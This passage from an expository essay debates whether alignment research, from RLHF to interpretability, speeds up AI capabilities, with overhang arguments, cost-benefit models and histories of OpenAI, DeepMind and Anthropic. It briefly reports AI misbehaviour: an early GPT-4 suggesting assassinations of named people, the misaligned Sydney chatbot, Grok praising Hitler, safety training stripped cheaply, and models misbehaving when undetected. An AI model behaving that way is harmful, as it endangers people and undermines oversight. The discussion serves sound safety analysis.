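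Ngo replied that he does not want to forbid questions either, and that he proposes better science because he has given up on a stricter definition of alignment. He objects to research organised around techniques. Asking whether a technique works yields a yes or no, which conveys little, whereas a researcher who is curious about a technique such as debate could learn a great deal from it. He compares this curiosity to Darwin's fascination with birds and beetles that other people found ordinary. He praises research on "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. He also approves of work on "double descent", in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the network grows, because it investigated something confusing and surprising, although he considers it much more relevant to capability.

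Marks and Ngo would both let alignment researchers ask capability questions, but they disagree about what should guide the research. Marks relies on practical tests to keep researchers from fooling themselves. Ngo expects such tests to pull them towards whatever works in the short term. In the debate example, the comparison with RLHF shows how much debate helped, but it does not explain why a judge believed the worse argument. A researcher would need Marks's kind of test to measure the benefit and Ngo's curiosity to investigate the judge's mistake.

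Doing both kinds of research inside a company also brings secrecy, so researchers who join one to escape the secrecy of groups like MIRI may still be unable to publish. Marks says he publishes less than he used to, in part because his work involves confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some of his work also makes the models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about the commercial race or worry about helping competitors.

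### The overhang argument

Some defenders of joint research think that even if it speeds up AI now, slower progress later would make up for part of the lost time. They reason that an easy improvement left unused is still available later, when chips are better and investors are willing to spend more. If somebody first uses it then, capability rises further and faster than it would have before. If researchers use it early, later progress has to depend on slower things, such as building new chip factories. The unused potential is called an overhang, and these defenders argue for using it up while AI is still fairly weak.

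Christiano accepts a version of this because he expects most of the effective safety work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, so he would give up some time now for more time at that stage. He would also prefer the training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since spending is harder to multiply once it is high. He even thinks the world would be safer if people had trained a model like GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million on a larger number of worse computers.

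In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano put rough numbers on the argument for language model agents, programs that let a model carry out a task in many steps. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now. If a fraction r of each day comes back, and later days are worth v times as much as present ones, one day of acceleration has a net value of rv − 1 present days, which is zero when r = 0.5 and v = 2. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9, which, with v = 2, give anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. Because the sign was so uncertain, he advised against speeding up agents on purpose. He used the estimate to argue that researchers should share what they learn about models' abilities, even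 if this attracts some investment.

The argument cannot justify speeding up everything. Christiano pointed out that accelerating every kind of progress by one day brings powerful AI forward by one day, so r must average zero. If r is positive for software, it must be negative for something else, and he thought it was well below zero for computing hardware. With r = −0.5, one day of acceleration loses the equivalent of two present days.

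### Speeding up every input

Ngo thinks people concerned about AI safety have ignored this limit in practice. The simplest model of progress is that things take time, so work done earlier allows people to do more later. An overhang argument works only if some other constraint slows progress later. But different people have used it to defend faster algorithms, more investment and wider public understanding of what models can do, each assuming that something else was the constraint. In *What just happened?*, Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed limit is always whatever safety advocates have not yet decided to speed up. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce a hardware overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the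 supply of hardware.

Increased spending has loosened the hardware constraint, which once looked like the firmest. Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. One commenter who used to find the hardware argument extremely convincing now doubts that a four-year delay to language models would have made later progress much faster. A rough calculation supports that doubt. If chips double in performance per dollar every two years, a four-year delay gives four times the performance per dollar. Anthropic reports that the computation used for the largest models once grew tenfold a year, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes about seven months. A delay would create a large overhang only if spending and chip production could also catch up quickly.

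The argument has another problem if AI can quickly improve its own software. Several people who work on AI risk take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems design better AI systems without needing more chips. A limited supply of hardware would then do little to slow progress, and researchers who sped up software to use up a hardware overhang would have brought the singularity closer. Ngo does not expect this, but he argues that people who do can no longer defend their earlier work by appealing to overhangs.

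Defenders replied that they had never denied that early work makes powerful AI arrive sooner. They claim that progress will be slower at each level of capability, because AI will reach that level while the world has fewer chips. Self-improving AI would also progress more slowly, since it would have less hardware for its experiments. A critic answered that self-improvement now seems likely to begin during the steepest growth in hardware investment, so the earlier acceleration came at nearly the worst time. Impressive models also attract money for chips, so early progress can cause some of the hardware growth it was supposed to precede.

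Marks agrees with Ngo. He thinks most of Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF have held up well, but he finds the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect", partly because a software-only singularity is possible. He can reject those arguments and still support joint research, since a careful comparison with a simple method is useful whether or not it gives researchers more time later.

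## The case for weighing each project separately

People on both sides of the separation debate still have to choose between projects. Soares would allow some theory that might advance capability, and Christiano wants an argument that each project addresses an important failure. Some researchers focus mainly on this choice because they think no field is safe or harmful as a whole. They compare how much each project is likely to help alignment with how much it is likely to speed up AI.

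Two projects in the same field can carry very different risks. Shovelain and Mckernon, in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), argue that finding out what an AI system values is much safer than finding out how it plans, because developers could use knowledge of its planning to improve the system. A field that sounds purely protective can also have side effects. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow would enable dual-use advances that could offset its safety benefits.

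The effect also depends on the audience. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that it matters who receives an idea and what they choose to do with it, even when the idea is a technical advance in alignment.

### Research as a tree of technologies

Charlie Steiner, in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), compares research to a game's technology tree, in which each technology helps players unlock others. Several versions of superintelligent AI, some safe and some unsafe, are far along the tree. The hastiest researchers start building the first version that becomes available, so the aim is for humanity to unlock a safe one first.

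Choosing what to work on would be easy if everyone cooperated, but other groups want profit, knowledge for its own sake, or whichever superintelligence they can build soonest. A powerful group can take the shortest route to a safe superintelligence that doesn't come too close to creating an unsafe one. A weaker group does better to guess which kind of AI will dominate and work on whatever would most help safe versions of it.

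In this game, a technology is good if getting it without any work would raise the chance that safe superintelligence comes first, given what everyone else is doing. The same discovery could therefore do great harm while reckless developers are one step away from superintelligence, but very little harm once they have found another way to build it.

Steiner distinguishes two ways in which alignment work helps other people, and RLHF is an example of the one that worries him less. Companies want RLHF because it gets complicated human preferences into a model, which is also why alignment researchers wanted it. He reasons that a method good enough to make dangerous AI feasible is presumably good enough to help with safe AI too. But such a method can still make larger models more profitable before anyone knows how to make them safe.

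Other people can use the results of one part of an alignment plan without carrying out the rest. For example, an alignment researcher might want a model to behave well on unusual inputs, and somebody else might use the same result just to make models competent in new areas. Steiner suggests asking who else would like to use a result, and how they could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. He is more concerned about alignment research unlocking a completely new capability than about existing products getting 5% better.

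He also doubts that the crowd of other AI researchers makes a single project insignificant. He estimated that there were roughly 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers. But only about 50 papers at ICML 2022, a large machine learning conference, were about robustness in deep learning. Most AI research also has little to do with superintelligence, whereas alignment researchers choose the questions that matter most for it. Steiner guessed that the effective size of the crowd was only about ten.

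The estimate depends heavily on how many researchers are already working on the problem. If ten researchers would solve a problem in two years, and the work can be divided perfectly, an eleventh working at the same pace brings the solution forward by more than nine weeks. With a thousand researchers, one more brings it forward by less than a day.

### A questionnaire for side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika offered a more practical tool in their 2022 paper, an "x-risk sheet" of 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own work. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential.) Eight of the questions are about how the work could make future AI safer, and six are about the balance between safety and capability.

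One question is "How does this improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?" Researchers must then argue against their own project by describing "a way in which this hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". Next, they tick boxes for warning signs. Researchers working on RLHF would probably tick both the box for work that improves general abilities such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or "executing clear instructions" and the box for work that advances safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities.

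Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five papers, including Jiminy Cricket, a 2021 project they had both worked on. Jiminy Cricket labelled the morality of actions in the code of 25 text adventure games, so that killing counted as bad and kindness as good. It compared how various AI agents behaved in the games and developed a method for reducing immoral behaviour.

On the balance between safety and capability, Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that the games overlapped with an existing collection, so the project gave capability researchers few new environments. On side effects, they admitted that the team had modified a shared software library to help the language model GPT-2 generate text more efficiently, which contributes to capability research. They still left the box for general abilities empty, because other tools already gave similar speed-ups and the marginal effect was low.

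The sheet revealed a side effect that readers of the original paper could easily have missed. But the sheet has no rule for combining the answers, and the people who judged the effect to be small had worked on the project. All five completed sheets are favourable, and two are about the authors' own papers.

Some of the other answers also look too generous. One sheet is for a paper on adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs designed to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but they don't count this against the paper because it was not part of that work. But in Steiner's game, a researcher has to predict such later uses by other people.

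Another sheet covers a mathematical proof that ideal goal-directed agents tend to seek power. Its entry for ways the proof might speed up AI is "N/A". But MIRI kept its own theoretical work on agents secret, partly because it thought such theory might advance capabilities.

### Ngo's two axes, and some additions

The effects of research are hard to predict, so in *Defining alignment research* (2024) Ngo recommends two general features that make research more likely to prevent misalignment.

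One is a focus on the worst case. Most machine learning research improves models' average performance, but the misbehaviour that alignment researchers fear may be very rare, and may happen mainly when a model predicts that it won't be detected. Ngo compares this to computer security. Ideally all software engineers would build secure systems, but in practice security takes different skills and usually suffers unless a team makes it the main priority.

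The other feature is an interest in how models think. Ngo borrows a distinction from psychology, where behaviourists studied how rewards and punishments shape behaviour, and cognitivists studied the mental processes behind it. He thinks explanations of a model's internal workings are more likely to hold for very intelligent systems in unfamiliar situations. Combining the two features gives a grid, for which he suggests these examples:

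| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power, and optimisation science is the study of training algorithms. Adversarial robustness means resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes. AI control means preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Concept-based interpretability means looking for human concepts inside a network, and mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out the steps of its computation. Ngo calls work near the bottom right alignment research and work near the top left capability research, though he admits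 the exact placement is subjective.

A commenter on *Defining alignment research* proposes changes to both axes. The commenter would ask whether research explains the underlying mechanism, because a researcher can look inside a network and still learn only that changing some setting raises performance. The commenter would also replace the worst-case criterion with whether a method is "robust", meaning that it works even when a single failure would be unacceptable. A "fragile" method is good enough only if people can fix the system after each failure and try again.

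The commenter then adds two axes. The first is whether research covers people as well as machines, since alignment involves both and people are confused about their own preferences. The second is whether it is precise, and preferably mathematical, though precision isn't enough by itself. Scaling laws, the formulas that predict how performance improves as models grow, are precise but don't explain why it improves. The commenter accepts that good research on most of these axes will also help capability, but argues that research at the other end can often do so too and is unlikely to be enough for alignment.

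Ngo's axes are better at identifying research that would help alignment than at predicting its side effects on capability. Agent foundations is in the best corner of his grid even though MIRI feared it might advance capability. Jiminy Cricket would probably be nearer the top left, because it measures the visible behaviour of agents in ordinary play, yet its known contribution to capability was tiny. To compare such projects, people need a way to weigh the benefit to alignment against the side effect on capability.

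### How good a ratio has to be

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* (2023) recommends comparing how much a project helps alignment with how much it speeds up AI. Most practical alignment methods do some of both, and labeling them "alignment" or "capabilities" doesn't show how much of each. On this view, RLHF counts as both, and the objection to it is that it does too little for alignment relative to how much it speeds up AI, because it helps companies sell products more than it helps anyone control a superintelligence.

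Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), had already worked out how good such a ratio would need to be. In one of their examples, a safe advanced AI requires 2,000 more units of safety research and an unsafe one requires only 200 of general AI research, so the world must produce at least ten units of safety research for every unit of general research.

If 2,000 units of safety research and 200 of general research are needed, a project that yields six units of safety research and one of general research leaves 1,994 and 199. Everyone else then needs a ratio of about 10.02 instead of 10, so the project has made the problem slightly harder. A project that yields eleven to one lowers the required ratio to about 9.995. Gooen and Shovelain compared three imaginary projects. A rat simulation had a ratio of 6, below the required 10, while a mathematics paper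 with 11 and technical advocacy with 14 both passed.

They didn't estimate real values or define the units. One commenter objected that alignment researchers might find a way to turn the safety problem into an ordinary capability problem. Some of the general research would then be necessary for safety, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as a side effect.

A ratio also leaves out the size of a project. A small result with almost no side effects can have an excellent ratio and still make hardly any difference.

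### A worked example

Subtracting a project's harm from its benefit takes the size of each into account. Suppose a project raises the chance of a good outcome by *a* percentage points but makes powerful AI arrive *t* weeks earlier than it would have without the project. If each of those weeks lowers the chance by *c* points, the project's net effect is *a* − *ct* points.

The numbers in this example are invented. Project A, a new training method, raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point and makes powerful AI arrive five weeks sooner. Project B, a test for deception, raises the chance by 0.4 percentage points and makes powerful AI arrive one week sooner.

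| Cost of each week (*c*) | Net effect of Project A | Net effect of Project B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | +0.75 | +0.35 |
| 0.10 points | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.15 points | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.20 points | 0 | +0.20 |
| 0.30 points | −0.50 | +0.10 |

Project A is better if a week is worth less than 0.15 points, even though Project B has more benefit per week (0.4 points against 0.2). Above 0.15 points, Project B is better, and above 0.2, Project A does more harm than good. Two researchers who agree about everything these projects would do could therefore still choose differently, because they disagree about what a week is worth.

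*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains one drawback of faster development. If developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research.

But delay can also add risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of how developers use their chips, separates "step risk", which comes with each gain in capability, from "state risk", which builds up over time. Slower research spreads the same gains over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Safety researchers can use the extra months to reduce later dangers. If a week of their work removes more risk than a week of waiting adds, *c* is positive. If it removes less, *c* is negative, and bringing powerful AI forward counts in a project's favour.

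### Guesses in one's own favour

Researchers can only estimate the three numbers. To estimate *a*, they have to guess how much a method will help with systems that do not yet exist. To estimate *t*, they have to guess what other teams would have discovered, and when. Steiner's figure of ten competitors is a guess of this kind, and changing it to a hundred would reduce a project's estimated side effect to about a tenth of its size.

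Researchers also have reasons to guess in their own favour, since their jobs and reputations may depend on the answer. *Project Proposal* (2019) describes a near-consensus among safety researchers that they needn't worry much about advancing capabilities, because somebody else would probably do the same work within six months. The author mostly agreed, because someone else had soon done every ambitious capability project the author passed up. But the author suspected "motivated reasoning" and groupthink, and knew of no thorough attempt to check the assumption.

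*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts that people who join OpenAI to work on alignment will usually look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one that is "just barely good enough" for them to tell their acquaintances a positive story about it. People with many ideas should do better than people devoted to a single big one, because they can drop the bad ones and still have others to pursue.

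Modest errors in the estimates can turn an apparent gain into a loss. With *c* at 0.15, Project A appears to gain 0.25 points. If its real benefit is 0.7 points instead of 1, and it brings powerful AI forward by seven weeks instead of five, it loses 0.35 points. Choosing the project with the highest estimate from a long list makes such errors more likely, because the highest estimate is often an overestimate.

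Another weakness is assuming the same harm for every week by which a project brings powerful AI closer. If some alignment research needs serial time, as Soares argues, the harm from losing a week depends on how much time is left. Using an average makes sense if nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it can still mislead people if many teams apply it separately, because small accelerations add up.

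### The alternatives rest on guesses too

Defenders of weighing answer that people who refuse to estimate these numbers still rely on them. A rule against any work that advances capability makes sense only if the lost time nearly always outweighs the work's benefits, and ignoring side effects makes sense only if they are nearly always small or harmless. Those are guesses about *a*, *c* and *t* for hundreds of projects at once, and they are harder to correct than a guess about one project because nobody has written them down.

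Steiner rejects both policies. He thinks doing nothing would be best only if every route to safe AI made unsafe AI possible much earlier, in which case inaction might gain a few months. Otherwise, he thinks alignment researchers have to accept some side effects but should sometimes turn down a project that looks safe and profitable. In a discussion of *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, another defender grants that side effects are real and that speeding up AI is bad, but objects to a critic who lists such harms without weighing them against the benefits, since most successful alignment work has some side effects.

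This reply doesn't make the guesses any more accurate, but some decisions don't need accurate guesses. If a team can get the same benefit while speeding up AI less, it should do so at any positive value of *c*. Jiminy Cricket, for instance, could have released its labelled games without the faster text-generation code. Anyone repeating the experiments would have waited longer for results, but the games would have been just as useful for measuring how agents behave.

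## The case that the distinction has failed

Researchers who weigh their own projects have to judge honestly what would have happened without them, and Ngo now thinks the alignment community has been failing to do so for about a decade. In 2024 he was still trying to define alignment research, an attempt that produced his grid of engineering and science. In *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, he concluded that the term had become too corrupted to be worth saving.

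### Ngo's complaint

Ngo still thinks that the alignment problem is real and extremely important, and that people close to the alignment community are making most of the progress on it. But he no longer knows of any widely used definition under which "alignment research" is reliably good for the world, because too much harmful or deceptive work is also called alignment research. So he won't promote the field as a whole or trust its consensus about which research will help.

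Ngo blames a habit of justifying research by its predicted consequences. There are many ways the future could go, so someone who already wants to do a project can usually find a scenario in which it helps. He uses "pragmatic alignment" for a community that accepts these arguments as reasons to build AI systems or work with AI companies, and that almost never challenges people who misuse such arguments. He includes himself in this community, and recently discovered that he had once downvoted an online post about criticising AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

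In the discussion that followed, Ngo described how one justification can depend on another. Type 1 research is direct work on the hard parts of alignment, type 2 is meant to produce more type 1 research, and type 3 is meant to produce more type 2 research. In his simplified history, MIRI did type 1 work and Christiano did type 2 work at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, did type 3 work by building larger models for people like Christiano to study. If each step has a 50% chance of succeeding, type 3 work leads to type 1 research only a quarter of the time, but it advances capability every time.

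Some people tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want, which Ngo calls "pessimization". He is confident that nobody should trust them, or a community that excuses them, with great power. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad, since that would take the kind of large-scale forecast he distrusts. In a later reply, he wrote that people should have asked much earlier whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capability research. He wondered how one could be extremely good and the other extremely bad if the two are so similar.

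### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Ngo's history begins with Amodei's push to scale up OpenAI's language models from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, largely on the grounds that bigger models would help alignment research. Ngo quotes Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, in which Amodei tells her in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He also quotes Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, in which Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the debate method, recalls struggling to make models follow instructions and then deciding to make the models stronger. Amodei went on to lead the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

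The quotations are good evidence that people at OpenAI gave safety reasons for scaling, but they do not show how much those reasons mattered to the decision.

The next step depends more on Ngo's memory. When he joined OpenAI in 2021, John Schulman, who had been there from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, a way of letting a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Ngo believes that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback, and ChatGPT left out the unreliable browsing.

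A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team supports part of this. The commenter remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously not a good reason to build WebGPT. So the argument was circulating, and at least one alignment researcher rejected it at the time. The claim about shared code still depends on Ngo and a source he does not name.

Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. He doesn't remember what safety case, if any, the team made for the launch, but he expects they thought somebody else would release a chatbot if they didn't. But the most likely competitors were also researchers who said they cared about alignment and used the same excuse. How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success is a separate dispute.

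### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind came to language models later. Its leaders expected intelligence to come from agents that act in virtual worlds. Ngo, who joined in 2018, remembers a secretive team that worked for a while on a huge game world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat one another. Irving then moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. Mallaby credits him with turning DeepMind towards language models, partly because he knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2.

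In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF and presented in its paper as an improvement in alignment. According to Ngo, Sparrow was important for the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. He quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

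Ngo recalls people arguing that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning agents. He doubts they meant it, because alignment researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models. This inference is weak, because a person could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error and still accept a short round of reinforcement learning on a model that has mostly learned from human text.

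Irving has since moved to UK AISI. In the statement Ngo quotes, he wrote that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI, and that he had hoped the benefits would be larger. He still thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

Anthropic's part in the history is the easiest to document, because the company published its reasons. Its first paper described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", and aimed to make the assistant helpful, honest and harmless. It said that researchers had previously lacked general and highly capable AI systems to study, and that it was now time to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor in those words. Anthropic had to create an assistant before it could make one safer. But nobody disputes what the company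 did, and someone who agrees with Christiano that alignment researchers need working systems to study would find the plan sensible.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023) that people founded Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI partly because they were worried about large-scale risks from AI. Warnings about AI tend to imply that it could be very powerful, which can make people want to build it first. Guest et al. expected further warnings to add little to this desire, because AI's potential was already getting so much attention.

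### Corrections to the history

Ngo originally cited the scaling laws paper by Amodei's team as a sign that Amodei would not hold back even work that plainly accelerated AI progress. He inferred this from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim, though he remains puzzled that a paper could come out against its team leader's wishes. He still thinks the paper did a lot to convince academics that powerful AI was plausible.

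Mallaby lists Christiano among the people who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo mainly faults Christiano for never criticising OpenAI in public while working there. People therefore took his reputation as support for the company's whole strategy, including parts he opposed.

A commenter also pointed out that Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic, had praised an OpenAI paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text. Yudkowsky said he was glad the researchers had realised that the method breaks down under too much optimisation, and had measured when. Ngo called this surprising, and said it might move him a little towards seeing the early work as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. If the early work was a reasonable bet, it is much weaker evidence of self-deception, because reasonable bets sometimes fail.

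Some readers thought Ngo relied too heavily on self-deception. One argued that honest disagreement explains as much. For example, someone who expects AI systems to do 90% of the work on alignment will accept a larger gain in capability now, because it also brings those systems closer. The same commenter guessed that the safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. That would not reassure anyone who accepts Soares's toy model, in which two years was enough to make alignment fail.

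### Marks on the other side of the ledger

Marks took the argument personally because he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Jan Leike, who worked on RLHF at DeepMind and OpenAI. He agreed that he should change course if that policy had made things worse, and he did not want to argue that this time would be different. As he read the history, he kept thinking he would have made the same choices as Christiano. But he did not think Ngo had shown that those choices had made things worse, because Ngo seemed to assume their benefits were close to zero.

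Marks considers it basically inevitable that progress on alignment will help companies sell AI. Many of the faults that customers notice most are alignment faults, and a method that solved deeper problems would probably fix those as well. A successful alignment programme would therefore have sped up AI too, so nobody can judge from the speed-up alone whether the programme failed. Marks also thinks people forget how commercially valuable very capable models are, even if they are not especially aligned.

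He then described how today's models could have turned out much worse. He thinks they can already cause a great deal of havoc and mostly don't because they refrain, with some help from safeguards. They could have lacked the rough account of their thoughts that they now write in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They could also have been excellent at making money but useless for tasks without a checkable answer, such as investigating why another AI system misbehaved.

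Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but put most of this down to luck, and warned against taking good results as proof of a good strategy. Marks accepted that there had been plenty of luck, and thinks all three advantages probably owe a lot to the choice of language models over other kinds of AI. That makes them hard to count in the field's favour. Alignment researchers deserve credit for the benefits only to the extent that language models would not have succeeded without them, and to that extent they also deserve blame for the acceleration.

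Others questioned Marks's comparison. One commenter argued that he was imagining companies failing to align their models but releasing them just as quickly, when in practice a company that cannot control a model will have trouble selling it and so will have less money for the next one. Another thought companies would fix obvious problems when they had to, so there was little to gain from fixing them early, and the time would be better spent on problems that are hard to see and unprofitable to fix.

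A defender of Marks replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to pay someone to work on it, but not obvious enough for the world to stop until it is solved. Companies might then fix it too late or only in part. But the defender granted that one more researcher makes less difference to a problem everyone can see.

Readers also disagreed about what "worse" should be compared with. If the alternative is that the safety community never existed, the community probably did improve alignment at each level of capability, since there would have been far less alignment research otherwise. Its record looks worse if the alternative is that the same people had refused capability jobs. One commenter complained that about 90% of Anthropic's staff work on capability, when many could have joined independent safety groups. Ngo's case is stronger on the second comparison, but an organisation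 can do less good than it might have without producing the opposite of what it wanted.

### Engineers who make weapons more precise

Ngo compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when leaders could find reasonable-sounding arguments for arming while their countries drifted towards disaster. Marks thought the comparison applied mainly to people who want their favourite company to win. He tests his own motives by asking whether it would be good for every AI developer to have his research. If so, he is probably not doing it mainly to help Anthropic.

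He suggested two other comparisons. A medic may wish the war would stop and still treat the wounded. An engineer may work on weapons targeting hoping to spare civilians, even though they know the same work will make the army more effective. Marks called the second comparison more contentious and thought it closer to the situation in AI.

Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to a group that sees the war coming and tries to prevent it. By 1905, the group's warnings about modern weapons have led several great powers to open new weapons departments. Some of its leaders go to work there, and their targeting systems are so precise that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Soon, working on such systems is the normal career for anyone who wants to prevent the war. Ngo says that this group is dead. It can no longer tell its sincere members from those who are rationalising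 or lying, and these insincere members confuse the matter whenever the group tries to agree on what it supports.

Ngo's story is about the engineers as a group, and it could be true even if many of them save lives. Whether they save lives depends on how the army reacts. A system that halves the civilian deaths from each strike reduces total deaths only if the army carries out fewer than twice as many strikes. Nobody can measure the equivalent numbers for AI, so Ngo asks whether the engineers are reasoning in a way that money and status easily distort.

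Marks first took Ngo to mean that good safety work lends credibility to a label that companies use to recruit people for harmful jobs. He thought this made sense, but did not want to join public disputes about which groups deserve support. Ngo replied that dropping the label would not fix whatever had allowed companies to take it over.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described how the company used its safety researchers' reputation. From 2018, it advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss such talk as science-fiction alarmism and to add that an expert team was making its AI safe. Changing this guidance took months of internal lobbying. The resistance came from mid-level staff who lacked the technical background to see that powerful AI might be near.

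### Who uses the result

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks no technical advance in alignment is safe in itself, because its effect depends on the people who use it. His argument would hold even if everyone in the field were honest. A model that obeys its users will also obey one who wants help building dangerous AI, and a truthful model will give that person true answers. Tools for understanding a model also help its developer improve it faster.

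Critch thinks advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, since companies immediately use them to ship products and build better tools for their own staff. But he doesn't assume that earlier is always worse. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to grips with AI, and unhappy about Altman's rush to build a $7 trillion computing cluster. Sorting research into alignment and capability therefore doesn't show whether the research makes humanity safer.

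GPT-4 also shows why it matters whom a model is aligned with. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI first trained it to be as helpful as possible to users, and only later to refuse harmful requests. A tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down. The model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, and gave names and reasons. This early version was more closely aligned with its user than the one OpenAI released, and more dangerous for that reason.

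Further training made GPT-4 safer because OpenAI did not want what the pretend radical wanted. If the person who controls a model intends harm, better alignment helps that person. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with. For example, a totalitarian government could use a well-aligned system for mass surveillance with less fear that it would malfunction. Becoming the principal is also easy. In 2023, someone with a copy of a model's parameters could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars.

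### When partial success adds risk

Better alignment can also do harm when nobody intends it. A developer that cannot trust a system at all will keep it off the market. If alignment researchers make the system somewhat safer, the developer may release it even though the danger to everyone else is still too high. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley".

For example, suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $5 billion and benefit society as a whole by $20 billion. An accident would cost the developer $20 billion, which is all it owns, and cost society $1,000 billion. The developer gains on average if the chance of an accident is below 25%, but society gains only if it is below 2%.

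| Chance of an accident | Does the developer release it? | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | $0 |
| 10% | Yes | −$80 billion |
| 1% | Yes | +$10 billion |

Researchers who lower the chance from 40% to 10% make the system four times safer but leave society $80 billion worse off. Their work may still be needed to reach 1%, so the valley is a stronger reason to control releases than to avoid the research. Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release at 10%.

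Fixing visible faults can also hide deeper ones. In early 2023, Microsoft released a blatantly misaligned Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. Guest and colleagues think the company could have used RLHF to improve it, but that the world may have been better off because it didn't. The chatbot did little harm and made many more people aware of misalignment. RLHF could have left them falsely confident, since it might not work on more capable systems.

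### Tools for censors

Ngo thinks work on making assistants "helpful" merged alignment with capability research, and work on making them "harmless" merged it with ideological control. He counts three of the six kinds of harm listed in an early Anthropic paper as clearly ideological, including social bias and extremist texts. Others would call some of these ordinary dangers, but somebody at the company had to decide what the model should avoid.

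Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods are tools for whoever controls a model. The paper won the Outstanding Position Paper Award at that year's ICML, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026). Every alignment method changes or suppresses some outputs, so Ball and Hackemann distinguish misuse from ordinary alignment. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

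Their clearest example is China. Chinese companies reportedly filter problematic material out of pretraining text so that a model never learns it. The internet regulator also reportedly requires developers to test each model with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Some control happens only after the model answers. Financial Times journalists watched the model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replace it with a refusal.

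Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. Its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions given to it before each conversation. It began to promote claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, and an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led it to praise Hitler.

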